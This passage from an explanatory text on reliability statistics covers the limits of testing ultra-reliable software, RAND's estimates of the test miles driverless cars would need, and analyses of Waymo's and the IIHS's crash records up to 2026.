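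This is only one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they consistently observed diminishing returns in their own work. Littlewood gives a second example, a system in everyday use whose designers changed both hardware and software after failures. After thousands of hours and several hundred failures, it still failed about once in 100 hours. Its improvement was slowing, and the data did not show whether the failure rate would eventually approach zero or settle at a higher level.

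Some faults cause failures far more often than others. Testing reveals these early, and repairing them improves the program a lot. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so developers wait longer for each failure and gain less from each repair. In 1984, E. N. Adams analysed problem reports on nine IBM software products and found very large differences in how often faults caused failures. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Faults in the most frequent group each caused one about every 19 months, but they made up only around 1% or less of all faults.

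Littlewood reproduces the figures for each product, which allow an estimate of each group's share of failures. In the first product, fewer than 2% of the faults account for about two-thirds of all failures. The rarest third account for less than 1%, so an ordinary user would notice almost no difference if all of those rare faults were removed.

At ultra-high reliability, however, the rare faults determine whether a system meets its target. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years has a failure rate of about 2.3 × 10^-8 per hour. If its failures were dangerous, that fault alone would exceed the limit of 10^-9 by a factor of 23, and five such faults together would exceed the detector's 10^-7. A test would have to run for thousands of years to have a good chance of revealing any particular fault.

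Littlewood and Strigini argue that a better statistical model would not help, because the problem is a lack of information. Someone who knows only the times at which a program failed has to watch it for a very long time before concluding that it rarely fails.

### Repairs that introduce new faults

Most reliability growth models assume that every repair works, or they average out the ones that do not. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can make the program worse by any amount. The earlier failure history provides no information about the latest repair. They also cite evidence from Adams that some large systems eventually stop improving because a repair becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it.

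The last repair may have made the software less reliable, and Littlewood considers this the most serious objection to growth models for safety-critical software. It applies at any reliability target. Testing a reactor protection system to a limit of 10^-4 failures per demand may be quite practical, but its developers still cannot rule out that the last repair did harm. The cautious response is to start a new failure-free test after each repair, but that discards the debugging record, which is the reason for using a growth model.

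The same problem arises when engineers retrain a neural network. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply reliability growth to AI systems by counting retraining as the repair. They warn that evidence expires when the model changes, and want engineers to retest whatever the change affects. Suppose the pedestrian detector has run for 20 million hours of driving without a dangerous failure and then misses a person in a wheelchair. The carmaker adds pictures of wheelchairs to the training data and retrains the network. Unless the carmaker can show that the detector still recognises everyone else as well as before, the cautious approach is to restart the count of failure-free hours from zero.

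Growth models are still useful in developing driverless cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied them to disengagements, when control passes from the automated system to the human driver, and found the predictions valuable for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. A driver may take over for many reasons that involve no danger, so disengagements can become rarer while the rate of dangerous failures stays the same.

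### Conclusions of the two papers

Littlewood and Strigini consider whether other evidence could make up for what testing cannot provide. They examine past experience with similar products, redundant versions and mathematical proofs, and find that each has its own limits. They think combining these with test results helps only enough to certify slightly higher levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli concentrate on redundant versions and conclude that showing the versions do not fail together takes as much testing as the original problem. They do not assess every other possible source of evidence, so Littlewood and Strigini make the more complete case that other evidence cannot fill the gap.

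Neither paper concludes that ultra-reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which contained complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue, as they later did about aircraft, that even if a system met such a target, "we would not know of our achievement" until after a great deal of operational use.

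Butler and Finelli apply the same reasoning to the choice of development method. Experiments can compare redundant versions with formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) at low or moderate reliability, but not at a failure rate of 10^-9, because there would be too few failures to compare. The method that does worse at moderate reliability could be better at ultra-high reliability. Engineers choosing between them for a flight-control system must therefore rely on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

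Littlewood and Strigini thought aviation's rules for writing and checking software provided far less assurance than was needed. Daniels and Tudor reply that nearly 30 years of service have made the situation less unsatisfactory than it looked in 1993. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021. Where developers had followed DO-178C or its predecessor, DO-178B, no failure of software to implement its requirements correctly had caused a crash that destroyed an aircraft in passenger service.

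This is good evidence that the standard works for the kind of software it covers. But it became available only after decades of flying, as one would expect from the 1993 argument. It also leaves out cases in which the requirements themselves were wrong, and a failure rate that measures danger to passengers has to include those. Daniels and Tudor mention the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the software did what its requirements specified and repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor failed.

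### The authors' later views

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that the basic message of their original paper was still valid two decades later. Some requirements had become stricter since then. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor had needed a probability of failure on demand of 10^-7, while that of the UK EPR, a newer reactor design proposed for Britain, needed 10^-9. Both figures are far stricter than the 10^-3 allowed for the software-based part of the Sizewell B system.

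Computers had become much faster and cheaper, so developers could run very long simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this, but noted that it raised other doubts, including whether the test equipment works properly and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. If the checker would accept a wrong answer, even a billion simulated hours without a recorded failure are weak evidence of reliability.

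They were disappointed that the industry had not recorded how well its methods worked. Formal verification tools had improved, for example, but nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what failure rate, if any, a developer could claim for following the practices it recommends for a given SIL. Without such records, it is hard to argue that good development practice can replace test hours.

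They also clarified that they had set no fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, although other writers often credited them with one, usually a probability of failure on demand of 10^-4 or 10^-5. How much a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. A few lines of code in a reactor protection system are a very different case from an air traffic control network. Their position is therefore more flexible than the word "infeasibility" in Butler and Finelli's title suggests.

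If they were to rewrite the paper, Littlewood and Strigini said, the main change would be to put more emphasis on confidence, meaning the probability that a reliability claim is true at all. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give an example of how much this matters. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a new system's probability of failure on demand is at most 10^-9, and is certain that it is no worse than 10^-3. The upper bound on the chance of an accident at the next demand is then

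0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5

This is ten thousand times the claimed 10^-9, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. A stricter claim would barely change the result. To lower it, the assessor would need better reasons to believe the claim, or a lower guaranteed limit on the failure rate if the claim is wrong.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, traces the question to the 1980s, when Littlewood began asking how Airbus had gone from setting a requirement of 10^-9 for its computer-controlled aircraft to claiming that they met it. He now asks similar questions about driverless cars, with an example target of one death in ten billion miles. Demonstrating that target at 95% confidence would take about 30 billion miles without a death.

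## The RAND estimates of test driving

A target of one death in ten billion miles is about a hundred times stricter than the record of American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how many miles of test driving a carmaker would need for the much easier task of showing that its cars match that record.

Google had more experience than any other developer at the time, with 1.3 million miles since 2009 and no deaths. Fortune (2016) quoted a statement by Paddock that even ten million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety. At the human fatality rate, ten million miles produce 0.11 deaths on average, so a fleet that drove exactly as well as people would have a 90% chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

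Kalra and Paddock calculate different distances for showing that a carmaker's cars are no worse than human drivers, measuring the cars' death rate, and showing that they are better than human drivers by some margin. They convert miles into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year.

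### No worse than human drivers

The zero-failure bound, applied to miles instead of demands, gives the distance needed to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a death in any one mile is at most F, the cars must drive about 3/F miles without a death. At the human rate of 1.09 × 10^-8, that is 275 million miles, which would take the fleet 12.5 years. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for vehicle components, the distance would fall to 64 million miles and the time to about three years.

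Kalra and Paddock regard 275 million miles as a lower limit because they expect driverless cars to kill someone eventually. A tester who plans from the start to allow for one death needs 435 million miles.

The RAND estimates use the same reasoning as the 1993 papers on aircraft software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the RAND researchers cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini. He saw nothing outdated in the RAND calculations, though, and thought a Bayesian version would give similar answers.

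### Measuring the death rate

A test without deaths gives an upper limit on the death rate. An actual estimate requires deaths to count, and its precision depends on how many there are. If deaths occur at random, a count of x typically varies by about √x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 / √x. To estimate the rate to within a fraction δ, the tester needs

x = (1.96 / δ)² deaths

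n = x / F miles

Estimating the death rate to a precision of 20% requires observing 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years with the fleet of 100 cars. A precision of 5% requires about 1,540 deaths and 141 billion miles. Safer cars need even longer tests because deaths are rarer. If the cars killed half as many people per mile as human drivers do, observing 96 deaths would take 17.6 billion miles.

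A regulator is very unlikely to approve a trial that is expected to kill 96 people, so in practice this kind of estimate can only be made once the cars are in general use.

### Better than human drivers

Suppose the cars' death rate is lower than the human rate H by a fraction A. The tester counts x deaths in n miles, adds a margin for luck, and accepts the cars as safer if the result is still below the number of deaths that human drivers would have caused over the same distance:

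x + 1.645 × √x < n × H

The factor 1.645 limits the risk of accepting cars that are no better than people to about 5%. Replacing x with the expected number of deaths, n × (1 − A) × H, and solving for n gives

n = 1.645² × (1 − A) / (A² × H)

For a 20% improvement, n is 5 billion miles, which would take the fleet about 225 years to drive. Human drivers would cause 54 deaths over that distance and the driverless cars about 43. Adding the margin to 43 gives almost exactly 54, so the cars would fail the test if they caused even slightly more deaths than expected. A carmaker whose cars really are 20% safer therefore has only an even chance of proving it.

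That chance is the power of the test, the probability that it detects a real improvement. Good cars often fail a test with low power, which can delay a technology that would have saved lives. To raise the power from 50% to 80%, Kalra and Paddock replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842. This raises the distance to 11 billion miles and the time to 518 years. Over that distance, human drivers would cause 124 deaths. The cars would be expected to cause about 99, and they would pass with up to 106.

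The same formulas work for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. The table gives the distance for each measure, with the time for the fleet of 100 cars in brackets.

| Measure and human rate | Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher (95% confidence) | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | Miles to show a 20% improvement (95% confidence, 80% power) |
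|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 11 billion (518 years) |
| Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) | 1.6 million (1 month) | 51 million (2.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A carmaker can easily drive 1.6 million miles before release, but its cars are very unlikely to do so without a crash, since other drivers will run into them. Google's cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles. The last two columns are therefore more realistic for crashes. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving could establish only crash rates, perhaps after some years.

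### The size of the improvement

Because A is squared in the formula, halving the improvement makes the test more than four times as long. The table shows the distances for deaths at 95% confidence and 80% power. The last column uses exact probabilities for the number of deaths instead of the RAND formula, which is an approximation.

| Improvement over human drivers | Miles by the RAND formula | Expected deaths in the test | Miles by exact calculation |
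|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | about 2,200 | 220 billion |
| 10% | 51 billion | 500 | 54 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion | 99 | 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 6 | 1.8 billion |
| 90% | 70 million | 0.08 | 435 million |

The fleet would need nearly 10,000 years to show a 5% improvement in safety, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". Yet making every vehicle 5% safer would have saved over 1,600 of the 32,719 people who died in crashes in 2013.

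Large improvements are much easier to demonstrate, although not as easy as the formula suggests. Driving 70 million miles without a death shows only that the death rate is below 4.3 per 100 million miles, four times the human rate. The formula fails here because it assumes that the number of deaths follows a normal distribution, which is accurate only for large counts. Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only when the tester expects more than 30 failures. Under the exact calculation, any car, however safe, needs at least 275 million miles to pass.

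### Other estimates

In *Automated Driving System Safety*, Young (2020) objects to the normal approximation for this reason. He lists three estimates of the test driving needed: 5 billion miles from RAND to show a 20% improvement, 5 billion from Volvo for 50%, and 30 billion from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, for 99.9%. Using an exact method for zero to ten fatal crashes, he finds that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China need only millions of miles to show they are safer than conventional cars.

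His objection is correct for small counts, but exact probabilities make the RAND distances in the table longer. His figures are lower mainly because he asks a less demanding question, whether a fleet with very few fatal crashes has a lower rate than human drivers. Applying his method to the American death rate and a fleet with no deaths gives about 211 million miles. His "millions" are therefore probably hundreds of millions, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a normal approximation.

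The Volvo figure is several times higher than the one the RAND formula gives for a 50% improvement on American drivers. Comparison with a safer group of human drivers would explain the difference, because the required distance rises as the human crash rate falls. Young's figure for Sweden, where fatal crashes are very rare, is 1.9 billion miles.

Motorway driving is simpler to automate than city traffic, but a motorway test must be about three times as long as one on all roads because people have fewer fatal accidents per kilometre on motorways. In 2012 Germany had one fatal accident per 210 million kilometres on all roads and one per 662 million on its motorways. A test that allows up to five fatal accidents, at roughly 95% confidence, takes about ten times these distances, or 2.1 billion kilometres on all roads and 6.6 billion (4.1 billion miles) on motorways. A car twice as safe as human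 drivers would have about an even chance of passing.

The Mobileye figure comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They assume that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which makes the target 10^-9 per hour. A billion hours at 30 miles per hour is 30 billion miles. They prove that a system with accident probability p has a substantial chance of completing 1/p trials without an accident, so an accident-free record of that length cannot distinguish it from a perfect system. They do not use a normal approximation, contrary to what Young says.

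The 30 billion miles given by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is therefore a minimum, and a claim at 95% confidence would need three times as many. For matching human drivers, their method gives 30 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. The missing confidence level accounts for about a factor of three. The assumed human death rate accounts for another factor of three, since 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 30 miles per hour is about one death in three million hours. Their arithmetic is sound, and their large number comes mostly from the safety target, though they had an interest in making test driving look hopeless because they were proposing a mathematical safety model to replace it.

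The choice of target matters far more than these differences in method. At 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate is about 2.7 × 10^-7 per hour, some 270 times the airliner limit of 10^-9. Demonstrating 10^-9 at 95% confidence would take 75 billion failure-free miles. A fleet that could show in 12.5 years that its cars are as safe as human drivers would need 3,400 years to drive that far. At the same speed, the pedestrian detector's 30 million hours come to 750 million miles.

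### Crashes instead of deaths

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) suggested that crashes may be a more important measure than deaths, because seat belts and air bags, which driverless cars will still have, prevent many crashes from becoming fatal. He read one million miles from the RAND graph, a distance 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. This lies between the 1.6 million miles needed for reported crashes and the 0.8 million that would be enough if the human rate included unreported ones.

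Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, added that the test cars would have to drive under the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. In other words, the test must follow the operational profile. Driverless Future, a website on automated driving, notes that interstate highways carried about a quarter of American traffic in 2015 but had only about 12% of the fatal accidents. A fleet that stayed on interstates could therefore have about half the national rate of fatal accidents per mile without driving any better than people.

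A fair comparison must also count crashes the same way for Google's cars and human drivers. Seven of Google's 11 crashes were too minor to require a report to the authorities. Google's rate is about 850 crashes per 100 million miles with all 11 included, or about 310 with only the other four. The human rate is 190 for reported crashes, or 382 with an estimate of unreported ones. Google's cars look worse than human drivers or slightly better, depending on which two rates one compares, and four crashes are too few to establish which rate is lower.

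Driverless Future goes further than Bishop and calls the neglect of crash data the largest flaw in the usual calculation. A car that is good at avoiding minor crashes is probably also good at avoiding fatal ones, so frequent events provide information about rare ones. Driverless Future argues that it is hard to think of a plausible reason why a driverless car would have far fewer minor crashes than human drivers but significantly more deaths.

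A learned component could change the ratio of deaths to crashes. For example, a pedestrian detector that works well in town but misses people on unlit country roads would add few crashes to the total, but many of them would be fatal. American drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If driverless cars had half as many crashes, but each was three times as likely to kill someone, they would cause 50% more deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly expect the relationship between near-accidents and real accidents not to hold in rare, difficult situations.

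Crash data can still reveal a bad system early, and a low crash rate is some evidence of a low death rate. But the carmaker cannot calculate a death rate from it without knowing how often this particular system's crashes are fatal, and measuring that requires a substantial number of deaths. Serious injuries are a reasonable compromise because they are more common than deaths and more closely related to them than minor crashes are.

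### A changing benchmark and a larger fleet

The RAND distances assume that the human rate is fixed and known exactly, but American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. A carmaker that started a 12.5-year test to match the human rate might find at the end that the rate had fallen again. The benchmark also depends on which vehicles are counted. Motorcycles have about 23 deaths per 100 million miles, so leaving them out lowers the benchmark and lengthens the test. Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, for example by counting only crashes for which their cars were mostly to blame.

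He also points out that software updates can come weekly and may restart the count, as repairs do. Few carmakers would agree to leave their software unchanged for 12.5 years.

A larger fleet would shorten the test. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a message from Derek Jones, who asks why the RAND researchers assumed only 100 cars and calls their 400-year figure silly. Jones calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about five months.

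Strigini replies that the RAND researchers were asking how to justify allowing mass operation before it begins, and a fleet of 100 test cars suits that question. Putting 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass operation, and it exposes other road users to whatever death rate the cars turn out to have. Such a fleet can still provide the evidence, but only once the cars are in use. Driverless taxi services have since driven far more than Google's 1.3 million miles.

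## What driverless fleets have recorded since

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. That is almost 275 million miles, the distance RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover. Waymo drove about four-fifths of its 271.3 million miles in 18 months, and it reportedly had fewer than 4,000 cars in the summer of 2026.

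The totals cover Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo announced the June figures on 24 September 2026 in its most recent safety update, which reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than with human drivers. No other driverless company publishes enough mileage data for anyone to calculate its crash rate.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, requires from every company operating automated vehicles. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault. To compare itself with human drivers, it uses police crash records and traffic counts from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways because it has driven few miles on them.

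The benchmark gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely by location. In the March data, human drivers had 0.44 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 0.12 in Phoenix. A national average would therefore understate Waymo's safety relative to human drivers in San Francisco and overstate it in Phoenix.

The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the human total includes both cars' miles, so both cars must be counted as crashed. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Dividing crashes by miles for human drivers, but crashed cars by miles for Waymo, makes Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is compared with human drivers.

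Waymo calculates exact 95% intervals from the Poisson distribution, which avoids the normal approximation in the RAND formula. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied it to 56.7 million miles.

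The intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark. About 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to a government estimate, and Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in the June data would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust the benchmark for time of day because the traffic counts are annual averages.

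The human drivers in the benchmark include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many of their cars are old. The comparison therefore shows how Waymo differs from average driving, but it is weak evidence of how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo's cars also have no driver to injure, and sometimes no passengers. This can explain only part of the difference, because crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less common, and airbags can go off whether or not anyone is in the Waymo.

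### Serious injuries

In the March data, Waymo gives a human benchmark of 0.23 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes over 220.6 million miles. Waymo reports 47 fewer, which leaves three.

With three failures, the factor for 95% confidence is 7.75, so the upper bound on Waymo's rate is

7.75 / 220.6 = 0.035 per million miles

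This is about 15% of the benchmark. If Waymo's true rate were equal to the benchmark, the chance of three or fewer crashes would be less than one in 10^17, so luck cannot explain the difference. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the advantage to disappear, and none of the known problems with the data could cause an error nearly that large. Waymo's cars have had a far lower rate of serious-injury crashes than human drivers in these cities.

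The June figures are slightly stronger evidence, with three crashes compared with the about 58 that human drivers would have had. The count did not rise in the extra 50.7 million miles, but it may still do so, because Waymo leaves out crashes until it has obtained the police report. The table shows how much the evidence varies from city to city. The number of Waymo crashes is calculated from the percentage reductions that Waymo publishes.

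| City | Miles to June 2026 | Serious-injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Waymo's upper bound per million miles (95%) | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 32 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
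| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The Los Angeles result is strong evidence that its fleet drives better than local people, but in Atlanta a fleet that drove only as well as local people would have had a 15% chance of the same result.

### Deaths

At the human rate that RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. A record with no deaths would give 94.8% confidence, just short of 95%, that Waymo's cars are no worse than human drivers.

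Koopman made a similar calculation in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* when Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week. He estimated that the company needed about 300 million miles without a death, which would have taken more than 20 years at that pace. By June 2026 it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), enough to cover that distance in about a year and a half, but its record did not stay free of deaths.

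At least two fatal crashes in the five cities involved a Waymo car before the end of June 2026. The first was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. Miller (2026) recounts in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour ran into a line of cars at a red light and killed someone in one of them. The victim's car then bumped an empty Waymo. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls this the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle.

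The second crash was in Tempe, near Phoenix, on 14 September 2025. According to Waymo, as reported by Boing Boing (2025), one of its cars was turning right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Less than a second later, another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and drove off. Both crashes meet Waymo's definition, so they are presumably two of its three serious-injury crashes.

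Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. The factor for two failures is 6.3, which gives an upper bound of 2.3 per 100 million, more than twice the RAND rate. Drivers with the RAND rate would have two or fewer deaths over the same distance 43% of the time. The record therefore does not show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, and Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

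The RAND rate is an imperfect benchmark because it includes country roads and freeways, and because it divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas the Waymo figure counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. If fatal crashes involved 1.8 vehicles on average, as police-reported crashes do, the human rate of involvement would be about 1.9 per 100 million miles. That estimate is probably too high, which favors Waymo, because a car that runs off the road can kill its driver without hitting another vehicle. Waymo's upper bound of 2.3 would still be higher.

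Waymo appears to have caused neither crash. An analysis that leaves both out for that reason must also leave drivers who were not at fault out of the human benchmark. If that halved the human rate, Waymo would need about 550 million miles without causing a death.

A test at 95% confidence takes 578 million miles if two fatal crashes are counted and 711 million if three are. A third death occurred in Dallas in August, outside the five cities and after the June data (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo also cannot simply extend the test after each death until it passes.

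### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

Teoh and colleagues wanted to compare all crashes that people would normally report to the police, including ones without injuries. Driverless companies had to report much smaller incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers started with 1,692 reports from all companies, removed duplicates to get 977 incidents, and then dropped those that were not on public roads, were not crashes, or happened with a human driving. They read the company's description of each of the remaining 736 and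 judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the rest.

They judged 22% of the incidents reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo without a driver. Smart Cities Dive reports resulting rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. Allowing for random variation in a count of 64, the reduction is between about 60% and 76%.

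This range does not account for the subjective judgements, which Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance, so the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded about 140 Waymo crashes to erase the difference. That seems very unlikely, but a smaller bias could easily change the 68% figure by several percentage points.

The results vary widely between cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Teoh et al., IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven little there. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes, and their different human benchmarks probably also contribute to the gap. IIHS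 used human crashes from the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive most and people crash more often.

For injury crashes overall, the two methods find nearly the same reduction. Auto Service World gives the IIHS rates as 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. Waymo's June rates are 0.67 and 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Both are about two and a half times as high as the IIHS rates because Waymo includes injuries that nobody reported to the police. Since the two methods handle unreported crashes so differently, their agreement makes it less likely that the reduction results from either method.

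According to The Drive, the real lesson of the study is the limitations of the data. The IIHS largely shares this concern. Its president, David Harkey, said the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable because nobody can keep reading every crash description as fleets grow. They found 50 reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, which General Motors owned, but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published the mileage they needed.

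### Professional drivers as a benchmark

Other critics object to the comparison with average drivers. Researchers at Hunter College in New York compared Waymo's national record with that of the city's taxis and ride-hail cars. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reports that they found three crashes with deaths or serious injuries for Waymo and 16 for the New York fleet, which had driven much further. They concluded that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 1.5 times as high, but later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data.

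The calculation was weak even before the retraction. A count of three is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the ratio of 1.5 could have been as low as 0.3 or as high as 4.4. One of the three crashes was the San Francisco collision in which the Waymo was waiting at a red light.

The researchers' comparison with professional drivers is still worth taking seriously, because a robotaxi often replaces one. They believed that New York's professional drivers were 14 times safer than typical drivers. Had that been true, and had it applied in Waymo's cities, the number of serious-injury crashes expected in the March data would have fallen from 50 to between three and four. Waymo's three crashes would then not have been evidence that its cars were safer or less safe than professional drivers. Waymo says that no public data source allows a proper comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers.

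### Hours and dangerous failures

At an average of 15 to 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles took between 11 and 18 million hours. If the cars had had no dangerous failures in that time, the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence would be between 1.7 × 10^-7 and 2.8 × 10^-7 per hour. That would meet the target for SIL 2, but not the targets for SIL 3 or the pedestrian detector. Demonstrating the airliner target of 10^-9 per hour would take at least 165 times as many hours as Waymo has driven.

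The two fatal crashes correspond to an upper bound between 3.5 × 10^-7 and 5.8 × 10^-7 per hour. The largest driverless record in the United States therefore could not yet demonstrate the European Union's indicative value of 10^-7.

Putting a bound on dangerous failures requires a count of them. The crash record does not provide one, because it includes many crashes that did not involve a failure of the Waymo and leaves out failures that did not end in a crash. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and that the state found such incursions were recurring. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt there and its cars had hit nothing.

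Driving into a closed work zone can kill someone, but it does not add to a count of injuries or airbag deployments unless it causes a crash. Potter also reports, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, that the company then withdrew from freeways in all its markets, and that it had already stopped freeway rides in California once that year. The published comparison covers only surface streets, so its favourable results never applied to freeways.

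Ten dangerous failures of this kind in the 11 to 18 million hours would raise the bound to between 0.9 × 10^-6 and 1.6 × 10^-6 per hour, five or six times the zero-failure figure. Outsiders do not know how many occurred, though Waymo may know from its recordings.

### Evidence before and after release

When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, it had almost none of this evidence. Teoh and colleagues report that its cars drove 74,000 driverless miles there that whole year. If they had no serious-injury crashes, the upper bound on the rate of such crashes would have been about 40 per million miles, more than 300 times the human benchmark for Phoenix. Waymo had also tested with human drivers on board, but they could take over before a mistake became a crash.

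Waymo also distinguishes between evidence from before and after release. It decides whether a system is ready using a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the risk is acceptable, and describes the crash statistics as validation after deployment. The good record is some evidence that this method works, but it was not available to anyone who had to approve the first driverless rides.

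If the cars had been twice as dangerous as human drivers, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 115 serious-injury crashes. The authorities would surely have intervened long before that, which is a good reason to expand slowly. A small fleet can show within a few million miles that a system is very bad, but confirming that it is better than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries takes many more.

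Waymo's record also comes from a driverless programme that survived. Uber's ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Before release, nobody could have used Waymo's later mileage to tell the companies apart. Each update raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the 271.3 million miles combine all the software and hardware versions Waymo has used, and a new version has driven none of them.

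## Why learned components make the problem harder

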